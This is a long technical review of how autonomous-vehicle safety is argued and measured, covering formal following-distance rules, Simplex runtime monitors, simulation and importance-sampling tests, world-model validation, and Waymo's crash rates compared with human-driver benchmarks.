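A developer can measure its own car's brakes and response time but cannot know how hard the car in front is able to brake. Assuming that the car in front could stop instantly would be safest, but the developer's car would then have to treat every moving vehicle as if it were parked, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the assumed values. According to Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, the standard IEEE 2846-2022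 formalises what a driving system may assume about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. An auditor can then compare the assumed braking rate with measurements from real traffic.

Assumptions about pedestrians are harder to choose. A rule for hidden pedestrians needs a maximum speed at which someone might emerge from behind a parked van. If that speed is a walking pace, the proof does not cover a running child, but if it is a sprint, the car will have to pass every parked van very slowly.

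Mobileye later adapted RSS to help human drivers brake early. *Vision Zero* (2019) claims formal guarantees of safety if everyone on the road follows RSS. This is a useful result about the consistency of the rules, but there is no city where everyone follows them.

### A simple controller in reserve

Nobody can verify a large driving model, so engineers often surround it with components they can verify. The standard design is called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as a complex controller that performs well but has no guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a runtime monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on critical systems. Traffic signal cabinets use a similar idea, with hardware that blocks conflicting green lights.

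The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent a crash. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 4 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop, so a monitor that switches only when an obstacle is 15 metres away switches too late. Engineers therefore work out the set of situations from which the safe controller can always recover, and the monitor hands over control before the car leaves that set. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that calculate during the drive where the vehicle could be in the next few moments. Filters for driving may also check the road boundary and whether a fallback manoeuvre is still possible, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

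A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. It measures the car's safety margin, for example how far the gap exceeds the RSS minimum, and a rule limits how fast this margin may shrink. If the limit is half the margin per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink at up to 5 m/s, a margin of 2 metres at up to 1 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all. The margin therefore never becomes negative, provided the car can always brake as hard as the rule requires. At each moment, a filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the learned controller proposed.

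*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) points out that safety filters must solve an optimisation problem while the vehicle is moving and can "chatter", or rapidly start and stop intervening. Simplex avoids this but lets the learned controller act only within the region that engineers have certified for the backup.

Finding a suitable barrier function is difficult, so some researchers train a network to certify safety and then try to verify that network. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 networks of this kind, for control tasks described by two to six numbers. The best tools proved six safe and refuted the other six. Describing a junction with ten pedestrians would take at least 40 numbers, four for each person's position and velocity in two dimensions.

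### Needless interventions

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of a monitor in the driving simulator CARLA. Their complex controller was TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model. Their monitor found obstacles in lidar data with a simple geometric method and could brake the car. They simulated a missed obstacle by recording the model's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present.

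When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs with the model alone, but never with a monitor. This shows that the monitor works when the model misses an obstacle. The experiment forced the model to miss it, so the results don't show how often that would otherwise happen.

They then put the obstacle in the next lane, where it was harmless. Without a monitor, the model completed the route in all ten runs. With a conventional monitor, which could not tell the lanes apart, the car finished only once and braked to a stop in the other runs. A new version of the monitor used the model's estimate of where the lanes were and only eased off the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane. With this version, the car finished seven times out of ten.

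In a separate simulation, the monitor alerted the planner to a missed obstacle in the car's lane so that the planner could try to steer around it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. This is better than stopping every time, but a robotaxi that got stuck at a quarter of the obstacles it had missed would still be a nuisance. It could also be dangerous, since a driver behind may not expect a car to brake for no visible reason.

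Waymo (2026) calls its onboard validation layer "non-negotiable" for safe driverless service at scale. Because the layer is based on AI, Waymo cannot rely on the usual argument for a Simplex monitor, that the checker is simple enough to verify. A learned checker may well cause less needless braking than a simple one. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous trajectories it approves and how many safe ones it rejects.

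### Monitors with the same blind spots

A monitor can only check a plan against the information it has about the street. If it relies on the main system's list of objects, and that list omits a pedestrian, it will approve a path through that pedestrian. Bansal and colleagues avoid this by giving their monitor its own obstacle detector, which is guaranteed to find any obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance. The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within the range at which the detector is guaranteed to find the shortest obstacle that matters. A speed that is safe for someone standing in the road may be too fast for someone lying in it, because a person lying down is much shorter.

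The monitor and the driving model both use lidar, and the guarantee assumes that no sensor fails. It also assumes that obstacles stand still. Bansal and colleagues note that it extends to obstacles moving away from the car, which makes it useful on divided highways. They leave crossing traffic as an open problem, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

Using the model's lane estimate adds another dependency. Bansal and colleagues prove that this is harmless if obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. They count the two as independent because neither uses the other's output, but both use the same camera and lidar, and low sun could affect both at once. If both fail, the new monitor is riskier than the conventional one by their formulas. For example, if each fault had a 50% chance of affecting whatever depends on it, the chance of a system failure would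 be 75% without a monitor, 50% with the conventional one and 62.5% with the new one. The added risk may be acceptable in return for far fewer needless stops, but the developer should measure how often obstacle and lane detection fail together.

Simulations can also make the backup look better than it would be in a car. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the backup is a rule-based planner that gets the exact position of every road user from the simulator, whereas in a real car it would have to estimate those positions from sensor data.

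### Where stopping is dangerous

Most of these designs end by stopping the car, and their proofs treat a stopped car as safe. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition*, point out that this stopped state, called the minimal risk condition, is only the least risky one available at the time. They list nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including a software error, a lost radio link, sudden ice and roadworks. Some of these, such as ice, also make it dangerous for the car to stay where it stopped, because other vehicles may slide into it.

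Under the EU regulation, a fully automated vehicle that has stopped because of a problem may drive on only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the problem is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for a car whose fault persists, even if it has stopped on a tram line.

Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, propose comparing the fallback a developer designed with the one the car can achieve in a particular place. They grade both from T0, a seamless transfer to a backup, to T3, no usable fallback. A car designed to pull over reliably might be graded T1. On a street with cars parked along both kerbs, it might only be able to stop in its lane, which could lower the grade to T2. The developer would then have to qualify the claim, collect more evidence or remove such streets from the operational design domain. The test is demanding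 because many city streets are like this, but a safety case that assumes a free kerb would not cover them.

### What a proof is worth

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for proof because demonstrating safety by driving scales poorly. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and think that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. The proof of the following-distance rule applies to every planner that obeys it. Bansal and colleagues' monitor likewise assumes nothing about how the driving model works, so its proof, unlike test results, remains valid when the model is retrained. A proof also covers situations that nobody thought to test, as long as its assumptions hold.

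Critics can object that a system proved safe may still be unsafe if the proof's assumptions are false. The car-following rule depends on the lead car's true speed, and the monitor depends on working lidar and stationary obstacles. Perception is the hardest part of driving to assure, and the proofs largely assume that it works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose testing perception separately and using at least two independent subsystems to detect each object, which they say would reduce the data needed to about 100,000 hours. But all the subsystems can miss the same object, such as a child hidden by a parked van.

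The critics are right about where the risk lies, but a proof makes that risk easier to measure. A developer who knows that the formula depends on the lead car's speed can leave 29.2 metres instead of 25.7 to allow for a 2 m/s error, then test how often perception overstates the speed by more than that. That question is much narrower than whether the car drives safely, and recorded drives can help answer it. But a larger gap does not protect a cyclist whom the car never detects.

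## Simulation and track testing

Developers let the whole system drive in a simulator or on a closed track, where they can stage dangerous situations without hurting anyone. These tests can show what happens after a car acts on a mistake, such as misjudging another vehicle's speed, while recorded drives can show only how often it makes the mistake. Test results carry over to real streets only if the staged traffic behaves like real traffic.

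### Replayed, reacting and generated traffic

In log replay, developers run new software on the recording of an earlier drive. Suppose the recorded car slowed gently for a woman with a pushchair, and the new software would brake hard. The replay uses real sensor data, so it is good evidence that the software detects her. But the car behind moves as it did in the recording, whatever the simulated car does, and may pass through it.

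Engineers call a test open-loop if it only compares the software's plan with a recorded drive, and closed-loop if the plan changes what happens next. *WorldOcc* (2026), which presents a closed-loop simulator, reports that open-loop measures such as distance from the recorded path correlate poorly with closed-loop results. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes NAVSIM, the benchmark that Poh and colleagues used, as a hybrid that simulates drives on real recordings. *WorldOcc* reports that ranking driving models by NAVSIM score doesn't always give the same order as a fully closed-loop test.

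Re-simulation can model how other road users would react. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company worked out what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. Where the simulated car's path overlapped with another vehicle's recorded path, Waymo replaced the recording with a model of how people brake and swerve. For example, a driver behind a hard-braking car would brake too, after a realistic delay. Waymo considered this feasible because it had to predict people's behaviour for only a few seconds, which is much easier than simulating a whole trip.

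Developers can also generate the entire scene, which lets them test events that no car has recorded, such as a child lying in the road at night. They can build it in a physics-based simulator like CARLA or use a world model, a learned model that generates what the sensors would receive next. Waymo (2026) announced a world model that produces camera and lidar data. In one example, the simulation starts from a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and continues with generated images.

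### Turning a hazard into a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) defines three levels of detail for scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario gives each parameter a range. The car might travel at 20 to 50 km/h, and the pedestrian might appear 5 to 40 metres ahead, moving at 0.5 to 3 m/s. A concrete scenario sets each parameter to one value in its range, such as 40 km/h, 18 metres and 1.4 m/s, and a simulator can run it.

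The ranges can come from recorded traffic, expert judgement or regulations. *Think Inside the Chunk* (Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract test scenarios from the UN regulation on emergency braking. Its method scored 83 on the paper's accuracy measure, compared with 58 for the next best, but an engineer would still have to check the output.

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) explains that a logical scenario may also include probabilities. Developers can then draw concrete scenarios at random, with ordinary walking speeds appearing more often than sprints.

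The obvious alternative is to test a grid of evenly spaced values, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, as it does with slices of the ODD. Ten values for each of ten parameters make 10 billion tests. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) adds that a grid can miss scenarios more critical than any it includes. If a car responds well to a pedestrian 15 or 20 metres away but hesitates between braking and swerving at 18 metres, a grid with five-metre steps will miss the problem.

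A claim of full coverage is therefore only as good as the spacing and ranges used, and it applies only to the listed scenarios.

### How many runs a rare crash needs

Estimating a crash rate requires random sampling. Suppose each simulated trip ends in a crash with probability p, and a developer runs n independent trips. The estimated rate is the number of crashes divided by n, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(np) when p is small. To get a relative error of 10%, the developer needs about 100/p trips, enough to see roughly 100 crashes. If the car crashes once in 300,000 miles, the developer would need to simulate 30 million miles.

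Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the real probability of scenario x, and let c(x) be 1 if the car crashes in it and 0 otherwise. The crash probability is

P = Σ p(x)·c(x)

Now choose another distribution q(x), called the proposal, which favours dangerous scenarios. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

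P = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·c(x)

The developer can therefore draw scenarios from q, give each crash the weight p(x)/q(x), and divide the total weight by the number of trips. The result is correct on average, provided q(x) is above zero for every scenario in which the car could crash.

For example, suppose a pedestrian runs out on one trip in 1,000, and the car hits the pedestrian one time in ten. The crash probability is one in 10,000, so plain sampling needs about a million trips to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. If the developer makes a pedestrian run out on half of all trips, the car will crash on one trip in 20, and each crash gets a weight of (1/1,000)/(1/2), or 1/500. The same precision then takes about 1,900 trips. Those trips would produce about 95 crashes, which gives an estimated crash probability of 95 × 1/500 ÷ 1,900, or one in 10,000.

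The method fails when the developer misjudges which situations are dangerous. Suppose a wrong-way cyclist also appears on one real trip in 2,000, and the car hits one in five of them. This brings the true crash probability to two in 10,000. If the proposal leaves out these cyclists, the estimate will settle at half the true figure, and simulating more trips will make it look more precise without correcting it.

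Including a few cyclists barely helps. If they appear on one simulated trip in 50,000, more than 99% of test campaigns with 1,900 trips will contain no cyclist crash and will still give an estimate of about half the true rate. In the rare campaign with such a crash, the crash's weight of 25 will make the estimate about 66 times too high. The average over all campaigns is correct, but a developer normally runs only one. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that the usual diagnostic checks can miss such underestimates. It proposes estimating an upper bound on the crash probability instead, so that errors in finding the dangerous cases don't make a system look safer than it is.

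### Training other cars to be dangerous

Real traffic contains many vehicles that make new decisions every moment, so nobody can write a good proposal by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to find one. They first built simulated traffic from recordings of human driving. At each moment, the software identifies the vehicle that most threatens the car under test, and the network sets the probability that this vehicle does something dangerous, such as cutting in. The other vehicles drive normally. The network's reward depends on how much it reduces the variance of the crash estimate.

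Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train a network for a related task, which was to cause as many crashes as possible, because almost every moment of driving is harmless and provides no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues deleted the harmless moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in that experiment, and joined up the rest. The network then learned to cause crashes.

On a simulated two-lane highway, their method needed about 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate, compared with 190 million in normal traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. At a simulated German roundabout, the number fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. They also drove a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic. The estimates took 156 and 117 runs, whereas normal traffic would have required more than 20 million. All these figures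 are for a margin of error of 30%, and a more precise estimate would need more tests.

Feng and colleagues also encountered the missing-cyclist problem in practice. When they collected training data with the policy the network was still learning, crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. Collecting data with a fixed policy solved the problem in their experiments.

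They call the method unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same answer as their simulated normal traffic. If that traffic contains too few drunk drivers, the faster method will reproduce the error. The experiments varied only the road layout and the surrounding vehicles, not conditions such as weather. A later paper, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), uses the same kind of training to create tests that adapt.

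### An attentive human for comparison

A simulated crash is easier to judge if one knows whether a good driver would have avoided it. Too few early robotaxi crashes were serious to settle this question. During 6.1 million miles in 2019, Waymo's cars had 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 29 of them in re-simulation, and all carried a low risk of injury. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, therefore tested Waymo's system in reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers and other road users.

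Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, requested records of the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Outside engineers reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results. The team then excluded crashes involving unsuitable vehicles or roads, which left 72. They simulated these crashes with Waymo's driving system in place of one driver at a time. The system replaced the driver who did something unexpected, such as running a red light, in 52 simulations, and the driver who had to respond in 39.

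In the 52 simulations where Waymo's car replaced the driver whose mistake led to the crash, it avoided every crash because it did not make that mistake. In the 39 where it had to respond to someone else's mistake, it avoided 20 crashes without an emergency manoeuvre and had to brake hard or swerve in 16. In the other three, it was hit from behind and had no way to escape.

For those 16, Scanlon and colleagues compared the car with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired human driver who, unlike any real driver, always has their eyes on the conflict. NIEON takes over at the speed and position Waymo's car had reached. It reacts after a delay that depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent, then brakes and swerves as hard as people typically do in near-crashes.

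| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk from the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions could easily be chance, but the individual cases are stronger evidence. At least one of the two crashed in six conflicts, all involving a vehicle turning left across the driver's path. Waymo's car had the lower injury risk in all six, mainly because it reacted earlier. If the two were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 64.

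However, the test uses only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid. It leaves out situations that people handle easily but robotaxis sometimes don't, such as a construction zone with wet concrete. The comparison also doesn't measure how well each driver avoids dangerous situations, because NIEON is given Waymo's approach speed. In one case this speed was higher than the original driver's, and NIEON's injury risk was higher than in the real crash.

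SAE published the study in April 2026 (Scanlon and colleagues, 2026) with the same numbers, which therefore describe software that is now several years old. Waymo has kept using the benchmark. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had already described tests against a simulated human, and *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) uses comparison with NIEON as a criterion for accepting the system. Waymo can make the criterion stricter by shortening NIEON's response time, so an auditor should ask how the company chose that time. Waymo also cited a model of an attentive driver after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica.

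### A driving test for driverless cars

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test that outsiders could apply to any company's car without access to its software. It combines a competency test, modelled on a human driving test, with a "Driving Intelligence Test" that estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* describes the method, and *Part II* reports the results.

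The competency test covers 14 skills. To test how the car responds to a vehicle cutting in, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 examples of cut-ins from recorded traffic and described each by the distance and relative speed between the two vehicles. They graded possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake compared with human drivers, excluded the trivial and impossible ones, and chose 36 from the rest, with more from the riskier end. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

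They applied the test to Autoware in simulation. It passed six skills and failed eight.

| Situation | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the car's lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Another vehicle turning left | 99 | 55.6% |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Car turning right | 37 | 32.4% |
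| Car merging into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 72 | 2.8% |
| Car turning left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Pedestrian crossing at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |

The gap between the two pedestrian tests reflects failures of prediction and planning, not detection, because Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the true position of every road user. A real car with the same software would also make perception errors.

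The test is meant to certify a skill with 95% confidence, but a pass is less certain than that because the calculation assumes that a car which passes one case will also pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. An examiner testing a learned planner should worry about hidden failures between test cases.

Liu and colleagues estimated Autoware's crash rate by having it drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. The tests used importance sampling to make other vehicles more dangerous, as in Feng and colleagues' work. The estimate was about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the estimate should not be applied to robotaxis in general.

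The laps also exposed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. At one roundabout, Autoware tried to plan a path around a vehicle that was edging in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights.

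Liu and colleagues track-tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance feature, against a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. It passed all ten cases at about 20 mph, but ten passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in four. The first version of the study dates from May 2025, so buyers can also learn little from the result about Tesla's current software.

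### Checking the simulator

The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. Simulated sensors should be judged by whether the car would act differently on real data. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a test in which a driving model received real camera frames and versions of them processed by the simulator. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to stop or go agreed on 99.0% of frames. This is reassuring, but if the disagreements were evenly spread, a car that decides twice a second would still make a different choice about once a minute. The comparison also excludes scenes that a world model invents later in a run, because they have no real original.

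Simulated road users need their own checks. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares 1,715 simulated vehicles with recorded ones on how close they came to colliding, how sharply they accelerated or braked, and their speed relative to the car under test. A simulator must match the recorded distributions of these measures, but that is not enough, because it could produce the right amount of hard braking at the wrong moments.

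Liu and colleagues' simulated traffic had about 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. They also matched the mix of crash types, but they had adjusted the simulation's rates of human error to achieve this. A stronger check would compare the simulation with crash data they had not used to tune it.

Pedestrians are harder to simulate convincingly. In their test, Liu and colleagues define a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk by two numbers, the initial distance and the walking speed. A real pedestrian at the kerb watches the approaching car and may wait, hurry or turn back. If a robotaxi creeps forward because it predicts that the pedestrian will wait, the outcome in simulation depends largely on what the programmers assumed about the pedestrian's behaviour.

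Developers can also run the same concrete scenario in simulation and on a track, then compare braking, steering and stopping positions. Liu and colleagues drove a real car with Autoware around Mcity among virtual vehicles and observed crashes consistent with those in simulation, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light. They give no numerical comparison. They again bypassed perception, so the agreement supports their simulation of the vehicle and its planner but not of its sensors.

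### When one learned model tests another

World models make these checks more difficult. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes feeding generated camera views to the company's own driving software. *X-World 1.6* (2026) presents a world model for both testing and training driving models. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that its model can simulate situations "never directly observed by our fleet". Developers most need to test those situations, but there are no recordings of them to compare with the simulation.

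*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a world model must itself pass a test before its results count as evidence. Engineers build a conventional simulator from parts they can check against physics. A world model learns mostly from recordings of ordinary driving, which contain few of the unusual actions a faulty driving model might take. It may therefore show the car staying on the road after a steering command that would have put a real car in a ditch.

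One proposal sets out five levels of evidence for a driving simulator. At the first level, the generated video looks realistic. At the second, the scene also responds to the car's actions. At the third, the developer must state the conditions and length of time for which those responses are accurate, and the simulator must give no result outside those limits. At the fourth, it must be possible to tell whether a failure came from the simulator or the driving system. At the fifth, good results in simulation predict good results on the road.

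Oefinger and colleagues measured parts of the lowest three levels for two openly available world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025).

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Generated manoeuvre matched the command | 33% | 54% |
| Average error in the car's path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Path ended within 3 m of the right place | 8% | 28% |
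| Longest tested period with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced slightly more realistic video but followed commands much less accurately. Even Epona's 3.2 seconds would be too short for many tests, since a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 4 m/s² takes about 3.5 seconds to stop. Both models also responded poorly to commands to start or stop, a serious defect when testing braking for pedestrians. Newer company models may be much better, but realistic video alone would not show that they follow commands accurately.

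Testing one learned model with another is also circular. If neither model's training data includes anyone lying in the road, the world model may never generate such a person, so the driving model may never be tested on one. The risk is greater when both come from the same foundation model, as at Waymo. A driving model trained inside the simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. For example, it will learn to cut in if simulated drivers always brake for it.

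Developers can freeze the world model while the driving model trains, as in the research method that *X-World 1.6* cites, so that the two don't drift together, but this does not remove errors that were there from the start. They can also use different data or a different kind of simulator for the final test. *WorldOcc* avoids a learned world model, but it represents the street as a grid of occupied and empty space, so it cannot test whether a camera system recognises a pedestrian. Waymo can argue that its world model builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind, and may therefore be able to simulate things its cars have never encountered. That could well reduce the shared blind spots, but outsiders would need evidence of how accurately the model simulates such things.

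The most convincing way to test a world model is to compare its predictions with reality. A developer could record which of two software versions does better in the world model, and by how much, before testing both on a track or with safety drivers. If the results repeatedly agreed, that would justify more trust in the model under similar conditions. Crashes are too rare to provide much of this evidence, so the comparison would have to rely on more common events such as hard braking and close passes.

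A simulated crash is more useful than a simulated drive without one because engineers can check it. They can work out whether the other vehicle's movements were physically possible and recreate the scene on a track. If the fault is real, they can fix it even though the simulator is imperfect. A million simulated miles without a crash contain no such event to check, so their value in a safety case depends entirely on how well the simulator predicts real driving.

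## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

Crash data from real streets don't depend on how realistic a simulator is. Researchers can divide a fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. This comparison is difficult because the most serious crashes are so rare that the count may be too small to support a conclusion, and because robotaxi companies report a far larger share of their minor crashes than human drivers do.

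### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a fleet has a true rate of λ crashes per mile. Over m miles it will have λm crashes on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−λm), according to the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. A fleet with a clean record may simply have been lucky. To find how high its true rate could plausibly be, we look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

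e^(−λm) = 0.05, so λm ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/m

According to the statistical rule of three, a fleet that drives m miles without a crash has a crash rate below 3/m per mile, with 95% confidence.

Since 2014, the United States has had about 1.1 to 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, used a figure of 1.09. At that rate, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) calculated that this would take 100 cars driving day and night more than 12 years, and 10,000 cars about six weeks.

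Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's estimate that it would take 225 years to show a death rate 20% below the human one, or about 5 billion miles if the 100 cars kept up the same pace. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo says this is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report a separate death rate.

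The best independent study shows that a record without fatal crashes can be weak evidence of safety. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the road-safety institute IIHS, found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, they would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with about a one-in-three chance of having none.

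### Waymo's record

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo combines these reports with its own mileage figures.

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an early study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles. Waymo had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 4.68 for human drivers. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any injury, with suspected serious injury, and with an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, at 96% (95% confidence interval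 87% to 99%). No type of crash was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

Waymo's figures through June 2026 use the same methods.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

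The figure of 0.01 is heavily rounded, but the counts behind it can be worked out. Waymo says it had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 94.8%. The benchmark must therefore have predicted 58 crashes (55 ÷ 0.948), and Waymo must have had three. The city figures imply that two were in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

Based on three crashes, the exact 95% Poisson interval for Waymo's true average over this distance is 0.62 to 8.77 crashes, or 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. There would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer crashes if the average were 8.77, and a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more if it were 0.62. The interval is 85% to 99% below the predicted 58 crashes, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Any serious doubt has to concern the data or the benchmark.

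The count also limits conclusions about deaths. At the human rate Teoh and colleagues found, a fleet would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so Waymo was involved in at most three fatal crashes, unless there were others for which it could not obtain the police report. A fleet that matched human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

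### How Waymo calculates the human benchmark

The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, police in the United States recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash involving one of its cars, so comparing its rate with 1.9 would make the cars look much worse than they are.

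Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive. In a hypothetical city, drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If people drive 20% of their miles downtown, the city's average is 2.8. If robotaxis drive 70% of theirs downtown, the fair comparison is 4.8. A robotaxi fleet with one injury crash per million miles would be 64% below the city's average and 79% below the adjusted figure. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot also adjust for time of day.

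The last adjustment is for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's 82% reduction would be 74%. The estimate is national and may not fit every city. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag crashes this way, so those comparisons probably make its cars look slightly worse than they are.

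The adjustment for location matters more than the correction for unreported crashes, at least in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used police records for whole urban areas without reweighting them. Once the 32% correction is removed from Waymo's benchmarks, the injury crash rates from the two sources are nearly the same in Phoenix (1.33 per million miles in both) and Los Angeles (1.69 and 1.73). But for San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6 and Teoh's is 1.27.

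This is partly because their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not then operate. They also noticed a sudden change in the area's official mileage in 2024, which may be an error. Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match for dense city streets. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts, so using the lower rate there, with the correction for unreported crashes, would make Waymo's overall reduction about 71%. That is still a large improvement, but the second digit of "82%" deserves little confidence.

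Researchers have tried to standardise these choices in the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which sets out good practice for comparing driverless cars with human drivers. It recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 25% when the starting point is 750,000 miles, but by 50% when it is 250,000. The checklist is now being developed into an international standard.

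### Do outsiders find the same thing?

Waymo employees did most of this research, and Waymo supplies the mileage figures. The company publishes the data behind its results, and it would risk federal enforcement if it hid a reportable crash. Still, the best reassurance would be for someone outside Waymo to repeat the comparison using a different method.

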